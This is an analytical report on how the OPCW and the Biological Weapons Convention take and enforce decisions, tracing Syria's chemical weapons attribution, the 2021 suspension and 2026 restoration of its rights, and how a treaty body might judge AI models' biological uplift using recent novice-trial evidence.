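The margin in 2018 was narrower than in the 2021 vote to suspend Syria's rights. African states split 9 to 7 and Asian states 17 to 12. Argentina, Brazil and Guatemala had voted in 2016 to condemn the attacks but abstained this time. All three later voted to suspend Syria's rights, so their doubts in 2018 were probably about giving the OPCW a new power rather than about whether Syria had used chemical weapons.

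Members could not reach the same result by consensus at the OPCW's Review Conference later in 2018. They failed to agree on a final report, partly because they disagreed about what it should say on Syria. The United States also refused to recognise the State of Palestine as a member, which was a separate obstacle to agreement.

### How the investigators established responsibility

The Secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019. The team could investigate an incident only if the Fact-Finding Mission had found that someone used or probably used chemical weapons, and only if the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not already reported on it. It could not investigate Khan Shaykhun, because the Mechanism had already reported on that attack, or Ghouta, because that attack happened before Syria joined the treaty and the Mission did not cover it.

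From 33 possible incidents the team chose nine, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. It considered how much the Mission had already learned, how many people had been hurt, which chemical the attackers had used and whether more evidence was likely to turn up. It began with three attacks within a week on Ltamenah, a rebel-held town north of Hama, and published its conclusions on 8 April 2020:

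- On 24 March 2017 a Syrian air force jet from Shayrat airbase dropped a sarin bomb south of the town, which affected at least 16 people.
- On 25 March a helicopter from Hama airbase dropped a cylinder through the roof of the hospital. It released chlorine and affected at least 30 people.
- On 30 March a jet of the same brigade dropped another sarin bomb, which affected at least 60 people.

Much of the evidence on the two sarin attacks was chemical. Syria made sarin by mixing two components, and the main one, known as DF, contains impurities that depend on the raw materials and the manufacturing method. These impurities pass into the sarin and leave traces at the scene. OPCW laboratories had kept samples from Syria's declared stockpile when the organisation oversaw its destruction. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons* explains that the traces from Ltamenah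 shared a distinctive chemical signature with those samples. They also closely resembled the traces from Khan Shaykhun, and the team knew of nobody else who made sarin this way.

Somebody could have stolen Syrian sarin, so a match with it does not by itself show who dropped the bomb. The team therefore considered whether insurgents or a rogue military unit could have obtained and used the weapons, and ruled out both. It identified the aircraft, their units and the bases they had flown from. It had no comparable chemical signature for the chlorine attack, so that case must have rested more on the evidence about the helicopter.

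The comparison was possible only because the 2013 consensus had given the OPCW access to the Syrian stockpile. Without samples from it, the team would have found it much harder to link the sarin at Ltamenah to the Syrian government.

### The standard of proof

The team required "reasonable grounds" for each conclusion. It defined this as enough reliable information, consistent with the rest of the evidence, for "an ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe that someone had been involved. The Joint Investigative Mechanism had graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient. The team used a single threshold, so the phrase "reasonable grounds" alone does not show how far the evidence exceeded it.

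The team called its standard consistent with those used in criminal prosecutions, which is true of the early stages of a prosecution. The standard's wording follows the arrest warrant provision in the International Criminal Court's statute, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Britain told the Council that the team's report left "no room for any reasonable doubt", according to the UK government's *94nd session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The evidence may justify that view, but the team did not claim to have proved its findings beyond reasonable doubt.

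The investigators did not claim to be a court, and they could not compel witnesses or rule on anyone's guilt. Syria refused to cooperate with them, and had also refused to let the Fact-Finding Mission visit particular airbases. The investigators thought orders for such attacks must have come from the highest military authorities, but they lacked the information to trace the chain of command.

### July 2020: ninety days to confess

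The Council took up the team's findings three months later. A draft decision sponsored by 40 delegations came to a vote on 9 July 2020 and passed by 29 to 3, with nine abstentions. The Council requested three things of Syria within 90 days:

1. It had to declare where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah.
2. It had to declare all the chemical weapons it still possessed, and the facilities for making them.
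3. It had to resolve every outstanding question about its original declaration.

The Director-General was to report within 100 days on whether Syria had complied. The Council also ordered twice-yearly inspections at the airbases the team had identified.

The OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020) lists how each state voted, as does the report on the 2016 vote. Thirty-two states were on the Council both times. Twenty-one of them voted yes twice, six abstained twice, and China, Iran and Russia voted no twice. Of the other two, Ghana moved from abstaining to yes, and Sudan from no to abstaining. The nine new members split the same way as the nine they replaced, with seven voting yes and two abstaining, so the one additional yes vote was Ghana's.

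In those four years the OPCW gained a new investigative team, which produced a detailed report on different attacks, but almost no government changed its vote. Governments may vote according to their alliances, or the states that voted yes may have found the evidence convincing in 2016 and seen no reason to change their minds in 2020. The votes alone fit both explanations, but the fact that six states abstained both times suggests that better evidence has a limited effect on governments that prefer not to take sides.

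Opponents had more support among the membership than on the Council. Russia read out a joint statement on behalf of 19 states, including Belarus, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, about the team's report. Three of the 19 cast the only no votes, and the other 16 could not vote because they had no seat on the Council.

The Director-General sent Syria a letter on 20 July offering help, but Syria did not reply. On 14 October, he reported in the OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2* (2020) that Syria had completed none of the three measures.

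This was unsurprising, because Syria had always denied using chemical weapons and blamed the attacks on insurgents. It could not say where it had stored the Ltamenah bombs without admitting that it had dropped them. An innocent government could not have met the demand either, because it would have had nothing to declare. The fairness of the deadline therefore depended on whether the investigators were right about who had carried out the attacks.

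### April 2021: Syria loses its vote

The Council had agreed to recommend action to the Conference if Syria missed the deadline. The Conference met in two parts because of the pandemic and took up the matter in April 2021. A few days earlier, on 12 April, the Investigation and Identification Team had published a second report, in which it held Syria responsible for an attack on the town of Saraqib in February 2018.

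On 21 April the Conference voted 87 to 15 to adopt the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), which suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in either body. The Conference acted under Article XII of the treaty, which allows it to restrict the rights of a state that has failed to correct a violation when asked. It had never used the article against a member before.

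Syria remained a member, with all its obligations, and could still attend meetings and circulate papers. It had no seat on the Council at the time of the July 2020 vote, so in practice it mainly lost its one vote among 193 in the Conference. Reuters later called the suspension largely symbolic, though also a political signal that members would not accept breaches of the treaty. The European Union welcomed it as "a strong message by the international community against impunity", according to EU Neighbours South's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2021), but the suspension did not give inspectors any more access in Syria.

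Yes votes outnumbered no votes in every region. The Trench concludes that a majority in each regional group supported the decision, but this is true only of the votes cast for or against. In Africa, 11 states voted yes, one voted no, 16 abstained and 24 took no part. In Asia, 16 states voted yes and 16 abstained. Some states also distinguished between a warning and a penalty. Mexico, for example, voted for the 90-day deadline in the Council and then abstained on the suspension.

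### July 2026: how Syria got its rights back

For more than three years after the suspension, Syria's government did not complete the measures the Council had requested. In November 2023 the Conference voted again, by 69 to 10 with 45 abstentions, to recommend collective measures against Syria's chemical weapons programme. The government fell on 8 December 2024, and the Executive Council held an extraordinary meeting four days later, according to the OPCW (2024). In February 2025 the Director-General, Fernando Arias, went to Damascus, where the new authorities accepted all the OPCW's mandates, including that of the Investigation and Identification Team. From March his staff visited declared and suspected sites, took samples, interviewed former weapons experts and collected documents that the old government had withheld from the OPCW.

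Members wanted to respond, but under the 2021 decision only the Conference could restore Syria's rights, and only after the Director-General had reported that Syria had completed every measure requested in 2020. The new government was cooperating, but it had inherited a secret programme with incomplete records and few people who understood it, so completing every measure could take years.

The members changed the terms in two steps. On 8 October 2025 the Council adopted Qatar's proposed decision, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (OPCW, 2025). It let Syria destroy dangerous remnants where they were found, under OPCW verification, and ended the compulsory twice-yearly inspections at Barzah and Jamrayah. It also encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension if progress continued.

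On 28 November the Conference transferred the decision to the Council. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) allowed the Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made", which changed what Syria had to show. The Council needed this delegation to act in 2026 because its ordinary powers did not allow it to undo a Conference decision.

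The Council then had more to consider about Syria. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets from the Assad period. On 15 June Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, munitions and storage sites that the old government had left out.

On 9 July 2026, six years after the 90-day ultimatum, the Council restored all three rights to Syria by consensus. Qatar had written the draft, and 66 other states sponsored it. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026) reports that, according to Syria's state news agency, no draft in the OPCW's history had drawn more sponsors. The same day, the Council approved plans for destroying newly declared material at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). Russia no longer had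 a seat, so the Council did not need its agreement.

Syria had not met the original condition. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) reports that 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised were still unresolved on 29 June. Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, defends the decision as a response to real cooperation. He stresses that Syria must still resolve those issues, and that the people who ordered and carried out the attacks remain criminally responsible.

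Relaxing a condition after setting it may lead the next government under sanction to expect the same treatment. But holding to the original terms would have kept punishing a cooperative government for its predecessor's secrecy, and given it less reason to keep opening sites. The Conference tried to discourage this expectation by stating that its decision created no precedent. The Council had used almost the same sentence in 2016 and in October 2025, so the members have now made several exceptions for Syria, and a future government could cite them despite these statements.

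The discoveries of 2025 and 2026 also bear on the earlier votes, because they confirmed the Secretariat's repeated warning that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Russia and Syria had treated that warning as part of a political campaign. The discoveries do not independently prove who bombed Ltamenah, although the newly available records may eventually help establish who did.

### Votes that failed

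Proposals have also failed in the Council, including one from the United States in March 2002 to declare no confidence in the OPCW's first Director-General, the Brazilian José Bustani. The American government accused him of mismanagement. Bustani believed it wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and made an invasion harder to justify.

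The Council motion got 17 votes in favor, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, which left it 11 votes short of passing. A month later the United States took the matter to a special session of the Conference, which dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the states taking part voted yes, but the Conference does not count abstentions. The Council motion would also have passed under that rule, with 17 of 22 votes. In 2003 a tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded Bustani compensation.

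Russia has also lost votes on its own proposals. In April 2017, two weeks after the Khan Shaykhun attack, Russia and Iran proposed a new investigation, with experts from national governments and a visit to Shayrat airbase. Opponents argued that the Fact-Finding Mission was already investigating, and the Council rejected the proposal.

A year later the dispute was over the nerve agent poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, and Russia proposed that the two countries run a joint inquiry with the OPCW's help. Britain objected that a suspect should not help run the investigation. On 4 April 2018 the Council rejected the proposal, with 6 votes in favour, 15 against and 17 abstentions. Russia's ambassador added the abstentions to the yes votes and said that 23 countries had declined to take the Western side, but adding them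 to the no votes would equally show that 32 had declined to take Russia's side.

In March 2021 the Council voted on a disputed addition to its agenda. Five members (China, Iran, Kenya, Pakistan and Russia) voted for it, 18 voted against and 17 abstained (OPCW, 2021).

The Bustani motion failed because of abstentions. The Salisbury and agenda proposals had more opponents than supporters, so they would have failed even if abstentions had not counted.

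### Did voting politicise the organisation?

Critics of these votes say that the OPCW used to work by consensus and that Western governments turned it into a political weapon. At the UN General Assembly's First Committee in 2016, a delegate said that work on the Convention had once been "exclusively consensus-based" and blamed the change on "some States" and their approach to Syria, according to the United Nations record. In 2021, many of the states that voted against the suspension also questioned the legitimacy of the Investigation and Identification Team. Russia complained that the OPCW and its investigators had exceeded their mandate, Quinn and Masterson report. In a statement that the OPCW (2022) published, Syria complained that the Fact-Finding Mission acted hastily on accusations against the government but slowly on the government's accusations against terrorists.

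Some of this is hard to accept. Members did not always work by consensus before the Syrian war, since the United States had forced two votes in 2002. Russia has also put its own proposals to a vote. The Joint Investigative Mechanism attributed attacks to the Islamic State as well as to the government, so investigators looked at more than one side.

The Western group could not have passed the decisions alone either. Of the 29 yes votes in July 2020, 10 came from the Western group, 7 from Latin America, 4 from Eastern Europe and 8 from Africa and Asia. The proposal needed at least seven of the eight African and Asian votes to pass.

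The Convention gives the Conference power to review compliance and to take measures against violations, but no article creates a standing team to name perpetrators. The majority relied on those general powers, while opponents thought that so large a new task needed wider agreement. Argentina, Brazil and Guatemala hesitated in 2018, which suggests that the question of the mandate worried some governments that were not allies of Syria or Russia.

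Supporters of voting reply that consensus would have left the attacks unattributed. This argument is strong for Ltamenah. By June 2018, the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used there, but Russia had vetoed the renewal of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which closed without reporting on those attacks. If the Conference had required consensus, any of the 24 states that voted no could have stopped the OPCW from identifying who was responsible. A separate UN commission of inquiry into war crimes in Syria could name those responsible, but the OPCW would have had no finding of its own on which to base the 2020 deadline or the 2021 suspension.

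One drawback of voting was a rise in abstentions. Between 2018 and 2021, no votes fell from 24 to 15, but abstentions rose from 27 to 34, and in Africa from 7 to 16. Eight states moved from voting no to abstaining, and six moved from voting yes. The Trench warns that governments in the global South may come to see these votes as a contest between East and West and avoid taking part. That would leave the Conference's decisions to a smaller group of states, and it could stop the Council from making decisions at all, because an abstention there has the effect of a no.

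## What does a decision by either body oblige a state to do?

A decision by the OPCW's Executive Council or Conference can send inspectors to a state or take away its vote, but it rarely adds to what the state must do under the treaty. The main exception is a change to the treaty's technical annexes, which binds every member, including those that voted against it. A BWC Review Conference can agree by consensus on what the BWC means, but it has no penalties to impose. Neither body can force a state to comply. The UN Security Council can try, unless a permanent member vetoes it.

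Adopting a decision, creating a legal duty and getting a state to comply are three different things, as the destruction of the American and Russian chemical stockpiles shows. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave owners of chemical weapons ten years to destroy them and allowed an extension of at most five more, to 29 April 2012. The treaty itself imposed this duty, so it did not depend on any later decision. But by the end of 2011 Russia had destroyed only about 60% of its 40,000 tons and the United States about 90% of its 28,000 tons, according to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2014).

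In December 2011 the Conference adopted a decision for states that would miss the deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. They had to set a date for finishing, report regularly and receive visits from the Executive Council. Trapp (2019) points out in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the decision mentions "compliance" only twice, both times in its preamble. Members had considered using the treaty's penalties but decided that would be politically unwise. Iran complained that the text neither recognised a case of non-compliance nor reported it to the UN. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. A clear legal duty had not been enough to make either state finish on time, and the decision relied on their cooperation.

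### Requests, suspensions and recommendations

The Executive Council's main power over a state is to "request" that it correct a compliance problem within a specified time (Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII, paragraph 36). Usually another article already requires the correction. The request adds a deadline, and a state that misses it risks a penalty. In 2020, for example, the Council asked Syria to declare weapons that the treaty had obliged it to declare since 2013.

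Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, if a state has not done what the Council requested by the deadline, the Conference may restrict or suspend the state's rights until it takes the action needed to meet its obligations. The Conference has done this only to Syria. It cannot expel a state, because Article VIII forbids depriving any party of its membership.

The clause on suspension contains the Latin phrase "inter alia" (among other things), followed by a reference to a recommendation from the Executive Council. Lawyers have disagreed about how much freedom this gives the Conference. Asada takes "inter alia" to mean that it may impose other penalties if they resemble a suspension. An earlier commentary by Walter Krutzsch and Trapp considered readings in which the phrase refers to the Council's recommendation, which might allow the Conference to act without one. Asada rejects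 this because a draft of January 1991 already contained "inter alia" but did not mention a recommendation. On either reading, the Council must first have made its request to the state. Fourteen Council members can therefore prevent a suspension by withholding their votes, even if most of the Conference would support it.

The Conference can also recommend "collective measures" if banned activities may seriously damage the treaty's object and purpose. Governments might stop selling certain chemicals or equipment to the offender. Each government can decline the recommendation, and the measures must conform with international law, so a government could not use the recommendation to justify breaking its other agreements. Trapp adds that the measures cannot include force. Some negotiators still worried that Article XII would intrude on the Security Council's powers.

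In cases of particular gravity, the Conference must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, but the Security Council does not have to act.

The BWC has no equivalent of Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Review Conference cannot give a state a deadline backed by a penalty, and a state that breaks the treaty keeps its full rights at every meeting.

### Do votes bind the states that lose them?

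An OPCW vote clearly binds the organisation's own staff, and it can require states that voted against a decision to help pay for it. Trapp reports that in late 2018 the Conference voted 99 to 27 to adopt a budget that funded the new team to identify the attackers in Syria. The 27 states that voted against it still had to pay their share, because Article VIII divides the organisation's costs among all members.

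It is less clear whether a vote can give a state new duties. Trapp considers the June 2018 decision to identify the attackers legally binding, but notes that some members regard it as in effect an amendment, which would have needed a different procedure. The answer depends largely on Article VII, in which every state promises to cooperate with the OPCW in all its functions. If identifying attackers is properly one of those functions, Syria had to cooperate with the investigators even if it opposed the decision, but it had no such duty if the Conference exceeded its powers.

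Supporters can cite Article VIII, which allows the Conference to "take decisions on any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention". The Conference relied on this power in 2002 to dismiss its Director-General, although no article mentions dismissal. As Asada explains, the tribunal that later ruled for him objected to the lack of a fair procedure. It acknowledged the Conference's "broad competence" and did not find that the Conference had exceeded its powers.

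Opponents can cite a 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which the International Law Commission (2022) discusses in the yearbook for its 2018 session. The World Health Organization had asked the Court whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, and the Court had to decide whether this question fell within the scope of the organisation's activities. One of the organisation's own resolutions suggested that it did. But members had adopted the resolution "not without opposition", and the Court held that it could not, on its own, show that they all read their founding treaty that way. By the same reasoning, the divided vote of 2018 does not prove that every OPCW member accepted the power to name attackers, so that power has to come from the treaty.

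Trapp's view still seems stronger. Finding out who used chemical weapons is much closer to the OPCW's purpose than ruling on the legality of nuclear war is to the World Health Organization's. The treaty's rules for investigating alleged attacks already provide for collecting information that might help identify where the weapons came from.

The treaty also does not clearly settle who decides whether a state has broken it. Some negotiators insisted that each government should judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to decide. Trapp infers that the Council has the power, partly because its voting rule lets it decide without consensus. The treaty is explicit only about challenge inspections, after which the Council must address any concern about whether a violation has occurred. Even then, although the Council can adopt a finding by 28 votes, the treaty does not expressly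 oblige the accused state, or anyone else, to accept that the finding is correct.

### What only the Security Council can compel

Neither the OPCW nor a BWC conference has powers comparable to those of the UN Security Council. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Chapter VII lets the Council impose sanctions or authorise force, and Article 103 gives members' duties under the Charter priority over their duties under other treaties.

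The Security Council can make an OPCW decision binding on a state. When the OPCW adopted the plan for destroying Syria's chemical weapons in 2013, the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force for Syria, although Syria had said it would apply the treaty provisionally. Security Council Resolution 2118 made the plan binding on Syria as a member of the UN.

The plan went further than the treaty. It required OPCW inspectors to visit any site that a member state linked to Syria's weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The Executive Council can vote to stop an ordinary challenge inspection, but it could not vote to stop these visits. But according to Trapp, no state ever used this provision, and the OPCW relied on missions arranged with the Syrian government's consent.

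The resolution's text relies on Article 25, although Trapp describes it as a Chapter VII decision. The Security Council undertook to impose Chapter VII measures only if Syria failed to comply. In February 2017, Western governments proposed sanctions over chemical attacks, but Russia and China vetoed them. Syria therefore had a binding duty and an explicit warning, but the Council never imposed the measures it had threatened.

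### Changing the annexes without ratification

The OPCW's members can create new legal duties for one another by changing the annexes to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which contain its lists of chemicals and detailed inspection rules. Amending the main articles is much harder. Under *Article XV*, a majority of all members must vote for an amendment at a special conference, and none may vote against it. Every state that voted yes must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect. It then also binds states that abstained or were absent, though any of them could have blocked it by voting no.

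The procedure for the annexes does not require ratification by anyone:

1. A member sends its proposal to the Director-General, who passes it on to all the others and has 60 days to assess its consequences.
2. The Executive Council recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. The members have another 90 days to object. If nobody does, the Council's recommendation stands.
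4. If any member objects, the Conference decides the matter at its next session, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
5. An approved change takes effect for every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council recommends or the Conference decides on a different period.

Without an objection, the process can take about a year if everyone uses all the time allowed. If a state objects, the change can no longer be approved by silence, and the Conference decides whether to adopt it. A state that loses that vote has no right to opt out. Under the whaling treaty, by contrast, an amendment to the whaling rules does not bind a state that objects to it, as the International Court of Justice explains.

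Members can use this procedure to make any change to the lists of chemicals, but only administrative or technical changes to the other annexes. They cannot use it to change the rules on challenge inspections or certain parts of the annex on confidentiality. If members disagree about whether a proposal is technical, the Conference decides that too, by the same two-thirds majority, so a majority large enough to pass a change can also rule that the change is allowed.

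Members first used the procedure to change the treaty's lists of chemicals, known as Schedules, after the Salisbury poisoning of 2018. The attackers had used a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-developed nerve agents that were missing from the Schedules. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two groups of these chemicals to Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list, and Russia later made its own proposal. Under Article XV, a proposal normally reaches the Conference only if a member has objected to the Council's recommendation. Both proposals reached the Conference, which adopted them by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal.

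Attacking someone with a Novichok was illegal even before it was listed, because the treaty's ban depends on the purpose for which a chemical is used. As Trapp explains, the ban even applies to chemicals nobody has yet discovered. Under the more specific duties the listing created, states may make or keep the added chemicals only in small quantities and for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and they must declare the facilities that produce them and open these to inspectors.

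No parliament had to approve these duties before they took effect. But the Conference acted by consensus, so the case did not show whether a state would obey a change to the lists after voting against it.

### How a consensus declaration can shape the BWC

The BWC does not give its Review Conference power to make binding rules. But under the general law of treaty interpretation, what members agree there can affect what the treaty means.

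The law on interpreting treaties is mostly in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. Under Article 31, an interpreter must start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and must also take into account any "subsequent agreement between the parties regarding the interpretation of the treaty". In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted conclusions on what counts as such an agreement. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) sets them out in full. The Assembly only took note of the conclusions, so they are not binding, but they are a careful statement of the law, and courts take the Commission's views seriously.

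The International Law Commission uses the BWC as one of its main examples. In 1991 the Review Conference specified that the treaty covers agents harmful to animals and plants as well as humans. The members adopted this statement by consensus, and it is precise and plainly about the treaty's meaning, so a government that developed a crop disease as a weapon could hardly argue today that the treaty covers only human illness.

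Such an agreement is only one of several things an interpreter must weigh, and it is not necessarily binding in itself. The Commission presumes that states which agree on a reading of a treaty intend to interpret it, not to amend it. A Review Conference can therefore clarify which agents or activities an existing ban covers, but it would find it much harder to create a duty with no basis in the text, such as a duty to admit inspectors.

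Many of the conference's decisions do not interpret the treaty. The BWC's support unit uses the term "additional understandings and agreements" both for statements about what a provision means and for guidelines on carrying it out. The yearly forms on laboratories and disease outbreaks belong with the guidelines. The Commission suggests looking at how states behave after a decision, because inconsistent practice may indicate that they did not intend it to settle the treaty's meaning. By that test, the forms look more like a political commitment than an interpretation of the treaty, because many members do not submit them.

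Consensus does not always mean that every government agrees, since a government can let a text through while dissociating itself from parts of it. Sometimes a chair declares a text adopted over an objection. At a 2002 meeting of the Convention on Biological Diversity, Australia formally objected to a set of principles on invasive species, but the president declared them adopted, and a footnote to the decision records the objection. The International Law Commission concludes that a decision counts as a subsequent agreement only to the extent that the parties agree in substance, whatever procedure they used.

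The International Court of Justice applied this idea in 2014, when Australia challenged Japan's whaling in the Antarctic. The whaling treaty lets governments permit the killing of whales for scientific research. Australia relied partly on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission that encouraged research that did not kill whales. The Court held that such resolutions are not binding, but may help interpret the treaty if members adopt them by consensus or unanimously. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of some parties, including Japan, so the Court did not treat them as an agreement on what the treaty meant.

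The resolutions still had some effect, because Japan had a duty to cooperate with the whaling commission and so should have given its recommendations "due regard". The Court found no evidence that Japan had properly studied whether it could use non-lethal methods instead. This counted against the programme, and Japan lost the right to continue it. Judge Hilary Charlesworth wrote separately that resolutions adopted by vote have "some consequence" even when they do not amount to an agreement.

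The judgment raises a problem for Sims's proposal that BWC members vote on a Final Declaration if they cannot reach consensus. A declaration adopted by two-thirds would carry less legal weight than one adopted by consensus, because it could not count as an agreement among all members on what the treaty means.

### The 2021 vote on chemicals that act on the nervous system

The OPCW has tried to interpret its treaty by vote. The treaty lets states use toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control, but governments have long disagreed about how far this permission goes. Tear gas is accepted, but drugs that act on the brain and can make people unconscious are a harder case. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of drugs related to the painkiller fentanyl. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. Giving everyone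 in a large room the right dose through the air is almost impossible. Critics also feared that governments could develop new chemical weapons under the cover of police work.

On 1 December 2021 the Conference adopted an "understanding" that the aerosolised use of such chemicals is inconsistent with the exemption for law enforcement. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions. The proposal needed 64 of the 95 votes cast, so it passed even though its 85 supporters were less than half (44%) of the OPCW's 193 members.

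Like the BWC's 1991 statement on animals and plants, the OPCW understanding is specific and concerns the meaning of a treaty. But ten members voted against it, so under the Court's reasoning in the whaling case it is not a subsequent agreement among the parties. The BWC statement, adopted by consensus, is therefore a stronger interpretation than the OPCW understanding, which received nearly 90% of the votes.

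The OPCW's supporters could reply that the International Law Commission treats the OPCW's Conference differently from a BWC Review Conference because it is part of an international organisation. How an organisation applies its founding treaty may contribute to the interpretation of that treaty, and Article VIII lets the Conference decide questions related to the Convention by vote. This is a good reason for the OPCW's staff to follow the understanding in their own work. The 85 states that voted for the understanding would also find it awkward to defend acting against it.

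The argument is weaker against the ten opponents. If a two-thirds vote could fix the treaty's meaning for everyone, a majority could use interpretation to make changes that any single state can block as amendments under Article XV. An opponent could therefore still claim that police may use these chemicals as aerosols. A court might reject that claim, but it would have to rely mainly on the treaty's wording and purpose. This could change if all the members, including the ten, came to accept the understanding in practice, because consistent practice can establish an agreement among them even though the vote did not.

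The members could not easily have used the annex procedure instead. Adding the chemicals to Schedule 1 would have barred police in every member state from using them, because states may not hold Schedule 1 chemicals for law enforcement. But Schedule 1 is meant for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and hospitals need fentanyl and similar drugs every day. An amendment to the law enforcement exemption would have bound every member, but any of the ten could have blocked it by voting against it.

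## Could either body judge what an AI model can do?

Neither the BWC's meetings nor the OPCW's Executive Council has the authority to rule on what an AI model can do, and neither can make a company hand over a model for testing. States could grant both powers in a new agreement. The deciding body would then need evidence, and the largest laboratory trial published so far would justify a halt under some wordings of the agreement's halt condition and not under others.

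### The gap in authority

The existing bans cover weapons that somebody makes with an AI model, but a halt condition would concern what a model could help people do, before anyone had tried. The model would usually belong to a company with no hostile purpose.

The ban on assistance is the existing text that comes closest to covering AI models. Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may not help "anyone" to do what the treaty forbids, and Article VII requires it to impose the same prohibitions on people and companies in its territory. Article III of the BWC is narrower because it mentions only help to states, groups of states and international organisations. A lawyer could argue that a government assists people planning a poisoning if it knowingly lets a company sell them an AI model that provides guidance on how to do it.

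That might support a complaint about a reckless release, but it would hardly support an order to stop training. A model in training has not yet helped anyone, and the skills that make it dangerous also help chemists develop medicines. The government concerned could reply that it assists poisoners no more than a university does by teaching chemistry.

The treaties' easier procedures for change would not fill the gap either. OPCW members can add chemicals to the Schedules without ratification, but they could not add an AI model, because it is not a chemical. A BWC Review Conference could agree by consensus that using AI to develop a biological weapon violates Article I, which is already the natural reading, but such an interpretation could not create a duty to stop training. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026), Mariami Khotcholava of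 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) argues that measures to strengthen the BWC must cover AI-enabled risks. Members can discuss such risks now, but they would need a new mandate to rule on a particular model.

A new agreement would have to name the body that decides, define when training must stop and how to test for that, give testers access to models, and oblige governments to enforce the halt. States could write it as a protocol to either treaty or as a separate AI treaty, of which several drafts exist.

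If the OPCW's Executive Council judged AI models, some of its 41 members might be voting on duties under an AI agreement they had not joined. A country that trains the most powerful models might also have no seat on the Council. The OPCW's expertise is in chemistry, whereas much of the concern about AI is about biology, and the BWC has no inspectors.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on uplift in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally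 block dangerous requests.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

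The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35 times.

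The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it produced. The researchers had planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn that the results may not be suitable for a worst-case estimate, because participants often failed to get accurate answers from the models, and because the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

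*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month, found much more uplift, but on computer-based tasks. It compared novices with and without AI on biology questions and coding exercises. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought it close to or above that of human experts. The two groups did about equally well on only one set of tasks, which were long written virology tasks. Novices can evidently get correct answers from a chatbot more easily than they can get the manual skill to carry out an experiment.

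### "Shown" or "not ruled out"

Suppose a treaty had contained the sample clause from the start of this report, under which training stops if a model at least doubles the share of untrained people who complete a set of laboratory tasks. In the trial, the share with AI was 0.79 times the share without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Because that interval includes 2, the trial neither showed a doubling nor ruled one out.

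The table applies five versions of the clause to the two studies. The probability of a doubling is about 7%, based on a rough calculation from the pooled estimate that Hong and colleagues published.

| Wording of the halt condition | Would the 2026 evidence meet it? |
|---|---|
| A trial has shown at least a doubling on the core laboratory tasks | No |
| No trial has ruled out a doubling on those tasks | Yes |
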